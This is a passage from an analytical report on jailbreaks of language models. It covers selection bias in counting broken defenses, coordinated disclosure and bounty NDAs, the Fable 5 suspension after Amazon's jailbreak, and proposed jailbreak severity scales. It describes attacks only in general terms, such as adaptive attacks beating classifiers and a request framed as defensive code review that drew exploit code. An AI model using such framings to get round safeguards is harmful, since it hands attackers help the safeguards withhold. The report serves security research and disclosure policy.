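Carlini and Wagner came closest to a census because they included every detector in the first seven papers on the subject. The 2018 team covered the accepted ICLR papers that claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model, but left out two defenses with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed to resist only attackers without access. If the team had included those three and failed to break them, the share broken would have fallen from seven of nine (78%) to seven of twelve (58%). Tramèr and colleagues picked one defense per idea. They state that they reported every defense they initially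 selected, so they did not hide any failures.

Nasr and colleagues left out one kind of defense because they knew their attack would fail against it in most of their chosen scenarios. In systems such as CaMeL, Tool Filter and IPIGuard, the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text, so planted text can't change which actions it takes. The researchers had reasons to omit these systems, which suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. But counting the three as unbroken would change the result from twelve of twelve defenses broken to twelve of fifteen.

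Publication adds another bias. Researchers usually publish successful breaks but not failed attempts, partly because a failure may only mean that the attack was poor. Suppose that researchers publish 100 defenses and others try to break 40 of them. They break 20 and publish all 20 successes, but only 2 of the 20 failures. The published record would then show 20 breaks in 22 attempts, a rate of 91%, although half the attempts failed. Nobody has tried to break the other 60 defenses, so those attackers might be able to break anywhere from 20% to 80% of all 100.

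Selection could also make the rate look too low. Defenses accepted at leading conferences may be harder to break than the many that appear only as preprints, and later attacks may break a defense that survived an earlier one. Without a complete list of defenses, nobody can say which bias is larger.

The attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with a stock attack to 71% with an adaptive one, and the rate against Circuit Breakers rose from 3.8% to 100%. Whatever share of published defenses is eventually broken, a few cases like these are enough to show that a low success rate for existing attacks doesn't establish that a defense is robust. The 2018 and 2020 papers showed that acceptance at a good conference doesn't establish it either. Readers should expect a determined attacker to get through a new defense that relies on a model to recognize attacks, at least until capable outsiders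 have tried to break it and failed.

The defenses that have held up come with narrower claims. Adversarial training offers partial protection against alterations up to a certain size. A fixed plan stops planted text from choosing an agent's actions, and an exact-match filter stops particular strings. None of them is claimed to recognize every harmful request, as a general jailbreak defense would have to.

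Measuring the failure rate would require a different kind of study, in which researchers draw defenses at random from a full list, fix the attacker's budget in advance, and publish every result, including failed attacks.

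## How attacks on commercial models are disclosed

Breaking a published defense often puts few people at risk, because many are research prototypes, but a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot may work on a product that millions of people are using. Whoever finds such a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing and how much of the method to reveal. Coordinated disclosure, the standard procedure for these decisions in software security, is poorly suited to jailbreaks.

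### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. Anthropic (2026) says it follows this procedure for bugs Claude finds in open-source software. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can arrange fixes with them and publish an advisory once the fixes are out. CERT/CC is part of the Software Engineering Institute and has taken reports since 1988.

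The usual waiting period is a few months. SplxAI's *Responsible disclosure policy* sets a default of 90 days for flaws the AI security company finds in other firms' products. SplxAI publishes sooner if the flaw is fixed sooner, and may wait longer if the other firm keeps in touch and is working on the problem. HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw in its own products to give at least 90 days' notice.

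If a researcher reports a flaw in a photo app on March 1 with a 90-day deadline, the researcher publishes the details on May 30 whether or not the company has fixed it, so the company has a reason to fix it before then. Once users have installed the fix, the published details are of little use to an attacker. Without a deadline, the company could put off the fix indefinitely while the researcher kept quiet.

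### Why jailbreaks fit the procedure badly

The photo app's developer can correct the faulty code, while a language model's developer may have no particular line to correct and may only be able to block the wording in the report. Companies blocked the published GCG strings within about a week, but one of the paper's co-authors still had new ones that worked. Publishing the method after such a narrow fix can still help attackers.

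People disagree about how often jailbreaks can really be fixed. Google has declined to run disclosure programs for them, arguing that fixes take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research nonprofit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI and others. Past defenses have been broken, which is a reason to doubt that such fixes last, but even a temporary fix could justify a short delay before publication.

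A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, as GCG did. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling out forms. Reporting a jailbreak to only one company leaves the others' users exposed, but if every affected company is told, more people learn the method before any model has been fixed. The companies may also finish their fixes at different times.

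The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but cannot recall the old one. People who downloaded the old version keep it, and a jailbreak that works on it will keep working. Private notice can still help, because companies that host the model can add filters to their own services.

Commercial models may also change before a software disclosure deadline expires. OpenAI opened applications for a bounty program on GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. On July 9, 77 days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the program would continue with GPT-5.6 and later models. If a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 had been reported on the first day and published after 90 days, the model's successor would already have arrived, and readers would have had to find out whether the jailbreak still worked.

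### What finders have done

The GCG team told the affected companies about its attack only days before releasing its paper, and made its code public. This was very short notice by software standards. But the companies did not yet know how to stop such attacks in general, so it is unclear what a 90-day wait would have achieved. Publication also gave later defense teams a standard test.

Other finders don't notify the developer. Many jailbreaks end up on social media, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, who blame a disjointed reporting system in which even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report. In June 2026 a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted an alleged bypass of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic disputed the claim, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

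In July, Pliny announced a jailbreak and described it as universal, but withheld the method. This kept the method from people who might have misused it, but it also prevents readers from checking Pliny's claim and finding out which models or requests the jailbreak covers.

Private reports sometimes get no substantive reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address that xAI, now SpaceXAI, gives for problems with its models. The email included screenshots of several dangerous answers, among them redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without saying so, but someone who gets no further response can't tell, and so can't judge when it would be safe to publish.

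### Transluce's two classes of flaw

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, is a detailed attempt to adapt the software procedure. Transluce is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, co-wrote *Jailbroken*. The policy treats two classes of flaw differently.

Transluce defines a "security vulnerability" as a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious users could soon use to do real harm, and for which a specific technical fix is feasible. The category includes ordinary software flaws and the few safeguard weaknesses that Transluce considers most severe, such as universal jailbreaks. Most other problems with a model's behavior, including flattery, manipulation and hate speech, are "behavioral flaws".

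Transluce generally reports a security vulnerability to the developer before publishing it. If the product is already public, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days, unless both sides agree to extend the period while the developer works in good faith on a fix. It may also warn other developers and hosting companies whose systems could have the same flaw.

Behavioral flaws have no set waiting period. Transluce decides case by case whether to give notice, considering whether a fix exists and whether the developer is likely to make it in time. It also considers whether secrecy would protect the public or only keep customers from choosing a safer product. For example, if a chatbot flatters users who describe delusions, early publication could warn families and would do little to help criminals.

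Transluce gives universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but the third condition in its definition requires a specific and feasible fix, and Google doubts that jailbreaks have one. On a strict reading, the 60-day rule would not cover a universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix, even though that could be the most dangerous kind. Transluce would presumably use its discretion in such a case.

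The policy also lists five exceptions:

- Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch.
- It may keep back some attack strings so that it can test later whether the developer fixed the underlying problem or only blocked the examples it received.
- It may give no advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
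- It may sign confidentiality agreements that override the policy, in which case it promises to follow the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows.
- It may remove sensitive personal information.

The exception for confidentiality agreements could matter most, because developers may require such agreements in return for privileged access. The 60-day limit may therefore not apply to the evaluations in which Transluce has the most access.

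### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce designed its disclosure policy to satisfy AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Most of the standard concerns the evaluation itself. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped write the standard, describes its main requirements as adequate access to the model, limits on conflicts of interest, evaluators' control over their own analysis, open methods, and protection of sensitive information.

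Under SecureBio's version of these rules, a developer sees a report before publication and can ask for the removal of confidential business information, but it cannot remove a result for being unflattering. When SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects the report's conclusions.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the standard's conflict-of-interest checklist because it requires staff to disclose only whether they work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer "No". In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the answer recorded on the checklist was still "No". By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests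 over the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence an evaluator. Written rules can't easily prevent this, because the evaluator may soften a finding without being asked. Even a disclosure policy that sets the date a finding becomes public cannot ensure that the evaluator stated it candidly.

### Safe harbor and flaw reports

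Testing a commercial model for jailbreaks usually breaks the developer's usage policy, so the developer could close the tester's account or, in principle, sue. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued for safe harbors, which are promises by developers not to do either to people who test in good faith. Protection from lawsuits alone would not be enough, because a researcher whose account is closed halfway through a study cannot finish it.

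In 2025 Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Stanford HAI describes as a framework for outsiders to report flaws and track what developers do about them. The paper proposes a standard report form and rules of engagement for researchers. According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), it also recommends that each developer set up a dedicated reporting program, accept anonymous reports, publish its disclosure policy, and commit not to take legal action.

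The proposal uses the word "flaw" because "vulnerability" usually suggests a security hole, and the researchers wanted reports to cover safety problems too. They also classify evaluations by their independence from the developer. First-party evaluations are done in-house, second-party evaluations are done under contract with the developer, and third-party evaluations are done without a contract. A jailbreaker who signs a bounty's confidentiality agreement is arguably no longer a pure third party, even if nobody at the company directs the work.

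A developer's promise binds only that developer. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for Anthropic and others, has joined a call for the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for good-faith security research to good-faith AI research.

Longpre then helped build FLARE-AI, a reporting tool released on July 1, 2026. Reporters enter six required pieces of information and up to 30 optional ones, and the tool prepares one report to send to every developer, coordinator and database that the flaw affects. In principle, they no longer have to file the same report a dozen times. But at launch the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations, and developers don't have to act on the reports they receive.

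### Which companies accept jailbreak reports

Several developers have disclosure policies that exclude jailbreaks. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith and follow its rules. It also says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But the policy covers websites, applications and similar systems, and excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic invites people to email jailbreaks to a separate address, but does not make clear whether the legal promise applies to people who do so. The policy also contains no promise to leave a tester's account open.

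Anthropic's public bug bounty, hosted by HackerOne, also excludes jailbreaks and gives a separate email address for them. OpenAI's open safety bounty excludes them too, though OpenAI periodically invites researchers to private campaigns on particular harms. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to harm, but like Transluce, it looks for a specific fix, which it describes as "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* excludes model safety issues and directs people to a contact address.

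Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programs they have. The researchers tried Google's alternative, the feedback buttons inside its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but has nowhere to explain the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgment. Google could therefore receive a report of an unsafe answer without the information needed to prevent similar ones.

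Legal caution may partly explain these gaps. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence. A company that acknowledges a jailbreak report and does nothing may look worse in court than one that never acknowledged it. Understaffed safety teams would also explain some of the silence, and outsiders cannot easily tell which is the cause.

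### What the bounties keep confidential

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for some jailbreaks through private bounties. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, entrants had to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first complete success and doubled that in July, when it made the program permanent. Anthropic said in 2025 that its program offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased version of its classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

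Anthropic also runs a newer program, launched on HackerOne in 2026, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, and its terms are much more open.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, CBRN | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants and invited testers | Accepted testers | Anyone |
| Nondisclosure agreement (NDA) | Yes | Yes | No |
| What participants must keep private | All prompts, completions, findings and communications | Any jailbreak or vulnerability, even after a fix | Findings, until they agree on timing with Anthropic |
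| When they may publish | With consent | With express consent | After coordinating with Anthropic |
| Reporting to other developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

OpenAI's NDA is the broader of the two. It covers communications, so a participant who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected a submission could not publish the exchange. Anthropic's NDA, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, is more explicit that confidentiality continues after a fix, because it mentions resolved jailbreaks. By their account, neither agreement has an end date. Under either one, a researcher who found that the same jailbreak worked on a rival company's model might not be free to warn that company.

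Danger alone does not easily explain the difference between Anthropic's two programs, since both concern serious harms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute it to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber program after the US government forced it to suspend Fable 5. A more charitable explanation is that details of a cyberattack may stop being useful once defenders have patched the software, while instructions for a biological weapon remain useful. This would justify permanently withholding the model's answers, and perhaps the prompts, but not the fact that someone succeeded.

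Many researchers want companies to put narrower restrictions on the outside evaluators they let work on their premises. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for limits on NDAs, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and public release of findings, with only a time-limited process for removing sensitive details beforehand. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that developers need security rules, such as company-managed devices and activity logs, but warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment's independence.

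### The case for publishing and the case for waiting

The argument for publishing begins with the companies' incentives. Developers like to report that their models withstood outside testing, and they grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria that outsiders can't see. If findings stay private, a developer can understate a problem or postpone fixing it with few consequences. Publication lets other researchers check the claim, lets customers and governments learn what the safeguards can do, and alerts developers whose models may have the same weakness.

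Attackers also read these papers and posts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Although they strongly favor more openness, they too think nobody should post a powerful jailbreak on social media, because people could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it.

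How much any one publication helps attackers is uncertain. Some effective early jailbreaks stayed online for months, so attackers often already had one that worked. That weakens the case for withholding another variation on role-play, but much less so for a new universal jailbreak of a model that can give real help with a weapon, since there may be no public substitute.

Secrecy can also backfire. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, some people may sell a jailbreak on a black market. Others may publish out of frustration, as an independent researcher recently did with six Microsoft vulnerabilities. When OpenAI opened its GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on Hacker News complained about the NDA, and one with relevant interests thought it "a lot to ask". Such objections might keep some capable testers away, but forum comments cannot show how many stayed away.

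Most of these arguments support telling the developer first when a jailbreak could cause serious harm and the developer can act on it. The main disagreement is about what happens next. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful answers permanently, but would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers. Eventually, they want an independent clearinghouse, modeled on CERT/CC, to receive jailbreaks, grade them all by the same criteria and publish totals for each model.

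Their proposal would withhold less information than permanent silence does, and it seems sensible for the most dangerous cases. But a general description can be too vague for another researcher to test and still give a skilled attacker a starting point. The clearinghouse would also depend on companies choosing to cooperate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from the credit and rewards it offered.

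### How secrecy limits replication

Suppose someone announces that a secret prompt worked on 90 of 100 harmful requests to a commercial model. Another team cannot test the prompt on its own requests or check whether it still works after the next update. The team also cannot tell whether the prompt exploits a new weakness or is another role-play story. If the requests are secret too, the team cannot measure how many would have succeeded without the prompt, given the same number of attempts.

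Readers also need the model's responses to check the judge. Nguyen and colleagues had the responses, so they could explain why translation did so well under keyword matching and so badly under a rubric. If a finder withholds the responses as well as the prompt, readers can't discover a mistake that large. Releasing harmless or redacted examples would help a little, but the finder would still choose which ones to show.

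Withholding attack strings can make later tests better. If Transluce gave a developer all its attack strings, the developer could block every one and appear to have solved the problem. The strings Transluce withholds can be used to test whether the developer's defense works on attacks it hasn't seen. Withholding them helps other people only if someone independent eventually runs the test and publishes the result.

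A finder can also give the prompt privately to an outside evaluator, who reruns it and reports whether it worked. This gives readers a second person's report without publishing the prompt. They still have to trust the evaluator, so Bak-Coleman's complaints about job offers and competitors' money matter even when the evaluator only confirms that the prompt worked.

NDAs can keep more out of the public record than withholding prompts does. When Pliny announced a jailbreak without showing it, the public at least knew of the claim and could doubt it. A bounty participant under an NDA may be unable to say that they succeeded, and if the developer publishes nothing, the success never enters the literature. Because confidential bounties can hide successes while academic papers tend to leave out failures, their results cannot simply be pooled.

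When disclosure terms cover jailbreaks even after the developer has fixed the problem, the people who found them cannot share them without the developer's consent. These jailbreaks would be useful for testing new defenses because they beat earlier commercial systems and are harder and more realistic than old GCG strings.

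## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report and the severity scales that followed

In June 2026, a jailbreak report that few outsiders had read led to the withdrawal of two commercial models. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the US government responded with export controls, which restrict what a company may supply to foreigners. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no accepted scale for rating severity. Anthropic drafted one that summer, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed another in November.

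### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers that block requests or answers that look dangerous.

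Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the matter with US officials. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

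On June 26, after two weeks of talks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department that included new guardrails.

The main change was a classifier that Anthropic trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% figure comes from a static test, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle variations on the technique.

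### The dispute over how serious it was

The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, Fortune (2026) reports. The order gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release, as quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

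Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be accurate, since Anthropic may already have had the findings from Amazon and judged that they needed no urgent fix.

The technique presented Fable 5 with what looked like defensive work on existing software. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said this gave an attacker little, because the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In later tests, Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit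 demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

Anthropic also argued that the behavior fell within a "safety margin". Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A jailbreak within this margin gets the model to do something Anthropic would have been fairly comfortable allowing. Anthropic contrasts these minor jailbreaks with narrow harmful ones, which obtain one kind of dangerous help, and with universal ones. It said no one had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reported that the model's safeguards had held in FAR.AI's own tests a month later.

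This argument applies less well to the exploit code than to the list of flaws. Anthropic later published the categories its classifiers use. It put finding flaws that other tools can already find under "low-risk dual use", and exploit development under "high-risk dual use", which it expects to block. A short demonstration that a small model can reproduce may be a trivial case of exploit development, but it is still the kind of work Anthropic meant the safeguards to stop.

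Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and largely took Anthropic's side. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). She said the researchers had found the vulnerabilities by asking the model questions. Moussouris is an outside expert, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, so she is less independent than a reviewer picked by both sides would be.

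Other outsiders could not check her reading, because Amazon's report was not public. They would have needed the prompts, the software, the responses and the number of attempts. Anthropic's comparison with other models names the models but does not give the number of tries each one had or say whether the testers told it where to look. Finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than confirming one in a file already singled out, so these details could determine whether the other models really matched Fable 5.

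The best case for the government holds regardless of which flaws the model found. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying abilities, and the safeguards keep the public from using the more dangerous ones. An official who learned of a bypass within days of release might reasonably worry about what a more determined attacker would find. The government seems to have been more concerned that the safeguards had failed, and Anthropic with how little use the answers were. HarmBench and StrongREJECT differ in roughly the same way.

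Even so, one narrow bypass is weak evidence that a much broader one is achievable. Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when it ordered the suspension.

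### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software security has long had a common measure for such arguments, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It rates flaws from 0 to 10, and companies use the ratings to decide what to fix first. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an issue of Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, argues that jailbreaks need a similar system because nobody will ever fully eliminate them.

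Anthropic outlined a scale on June 30, saying it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A fuller draft followed after Fable 5's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only help with cyberattacks, and scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
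| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

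Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak that produces output impressive to a professional hacker, but takes an expert in language models a week to reproduce, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker still needs expertise to sort good answers from bad ones.

The scores are added up:

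total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability

The total determines a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is alarming in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others, or because no fix will be available soon. The lack of a fix could therefore raise a jailbreak's level on Anthropic's scale but exempt it from Transluce's 60-day rule.

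The floor stops a developer from calculating a high level and then justifying a lower one. It offers less protection against a developer that scores the axes too low. The capability gain score matters most here, because a zero ends the calculation.

The Amazon jailbreak's rating depends heavily on that score. If other public models could do everything that Fable 5 did in the report, as Anthropic's tests indicate, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. The scale builds in the argument that Anthropic had made against the government. The criterion is defensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little direct harm. But a government that cared mainly about whether the safeguards had failed would have little reason to accept the rating.

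### The same behavior at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, software that a huge number of Java programs use to record events. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines an AI model that refuses to look for such flaws until somebody jailbreaks it.

The model's behavior is essentially the same in all three of the draft's Log4Shell examples, but the ratings differ. Two examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw. The jailbreak then gives an attacker something unavailable elsewhere, so its capability gain is high and its rating is more severe. In the third example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the rating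 falls to CJS-0.

A jailbreak's rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. The ban on lowering a level presumably applies within one assessment, since the Log4Shell example implies that a later assessment can assign a lower level. If a developer takes months to respond, the jailbreak may become less severe simply because other tools have improved.

Those other tools include competitors' models. Suppose only Fable 5 can find a certain class of flaw, and a jailbreak gets it to do so. Another company then releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. The jailbreak of Fable 5 now provides little or no capability gain, although attackers are better equipped. The lower rating correctly reflects what the jailbreak adds, but it would mislead someone who used such ratings to track the overall danger.

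The moving baseline also makes Anthropic's categories hard to apply. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and to be more permissive about the rest. But a classifier often can't predict which kind of flaw a search will turn up, and the boundary between the two kinds shifts with every new model release. This helps explain why Anthropic wants a wide safety margin.

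### What publishing does to the score

The discoverability axis gives a technique the full score once it is public. If a technique takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, the score can be zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity without any change to the technique or the model.

Suppose a jailbreak scores 8 points on the other three axes, and discoverability is worth up to 4. The total is 8 while a trusted reporter keeps the jailbreak confidential. If the reporter posts it online, the total rises to 12, which may move it up a level. A jailbreak with zero capability gain stays at CJS-0 even if it is published.

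This makes sense as a guide to urgency. A method known only to one careful person is less likely to cause harm this week than the same method posted on a popular forum, so a developer with limited staff should usually deal with the public one first. This approach works less well as a measure of how serious the weakness is, because publication doesn't change that.

In the June 30 outline, a technique scored low on this axis if it required specialist knowledge and high if it was already widely known. The later draft also allowed a zero if a trusted reporter kept the technique confidential. But one person's silence doesn't make a technique hard to find, and an attacker may discover it independently.

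The draft does not make clear how to score a technique that is both easy to find and confidential. The Amazon jailbreak may be an example. By Anthropic's account it was simple, which suggests the full score, but Amazon had not published its report, which suggests zero if Amazon counts as a trusted reporter. Either score would leave that jailbreak's level unchanged if its capability gain was zero, but the choice would matter for a stronger jailbreak that was just as simple.

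An older system from 0DIN, which pays bounties for AI flaws, avoids the problem by scoring jailbreaks on factors that don't depend on whether anyone has published them. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score, from 0 to 10, depends on how many models and companies a jailbreak affects, how well it works across different subjects, and how dangerous the output is.

0DIN's score is also higher when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. The breadth axis in Anthropic's draft counts targets and tasks instead, so a technique like GCG would not score higher there for transferring between companies' models. This omission is notable in a scale intended for the whole industry, because a jailbreak that works on six companies' products puts more users at risk and takes more work to fix than one that works on a single product.

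CVSS offers another way to treat publication, by scoring a flaw's lasting properties separately from circumstances that change, such as whether working attack code is in circulation. A jailbreak scale could likewise rate the technique separately from the urgency of a response. Researchers could then cite a rating for the technique that isn't affected by their choice to publish it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

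Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon joined later. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses, including jailbreaks, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The members therefore already had a way to warn one another, and a common severity scale would help a company that receives a warning decide how quickly to act.

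The Forum's proposal for such a scale drew press coverage on November 10, 2026. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS and says it grades jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely match three axes in Anthropic's draft: capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization.

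If the Forum's scale gives a higher score to techniques that are already public, it will have the same difficulties as Anthropic's discoverability axis. If it doesn't, two researchers who find the same jailbreak will get the same rating whether or not they publish, but companies will need another way to prioritize public jailbreaks.

A scale backed by several large developers, unlike one company's draft, would let customers and officials compare reports about different models. It would also make it harder for a developer to invent a favorable standard after an embarrassing report. But the developers would still share an interest in keeping ratings low, since a high rating could lead to bad publicity or, as Anthropic learned in June, a government order. Outsiders could trust the ratings more if someone other than the developers assigned them, or if the evidence for each score were open to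 review.

### Incentives to report and to publish

A public scale could help people who report jailbreaks privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, finds that companies listen to its reports but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for fixes. With a published rubric, a researcher could at least ask which axis the company had scored differently and why. This would help most if the company had to show its reasoning, particularly any comparison with other tools that it used to justify a low score for capability gain.

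The discoverability axis discourages private reporting because publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity score. Anthropic plans to match its response to a jailbreak's severity, so a researcher who keeps a finding confidential may get a slower response than one who posts it. A bounty that paid by severity level could have the same effect. Anthropic's bounty for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing, so a researcher who reported privately there would mainly lose attention and prestige. A developer could remove much of the incentive to publish by scoring a confidential report as if it were already public when deciding what the reporter deserves.

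Publication carries a different risk. If a developer reports that a jailbreak's severity was medium until a researcher published it and high afterward, the researcher looks responsible for the increase. That would sometimes be fair, such as when someone posts a powerful method without warning, but less so if the developer had ignored a private report for months. Researchers without a lawyer or an institution behind them might stay silent, and then only the developer and anyone else who had found the weakness would know about it.

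Scoring jailbreaks by capability gain may also influence which ones people look for. To earn a high score, a researcher needs a leading model, a task that challenges experts, and evidence that nothing else available can do it. Few university groups can supply all three, and demonstrating the gain may require producing the material that the safeguards are meant to block. Another role-play variation against a small open model would probably score zero, even with an attack success rate of 95%. Rando has asked colleagues to stop writing most papers of this kind and might welcome that result.

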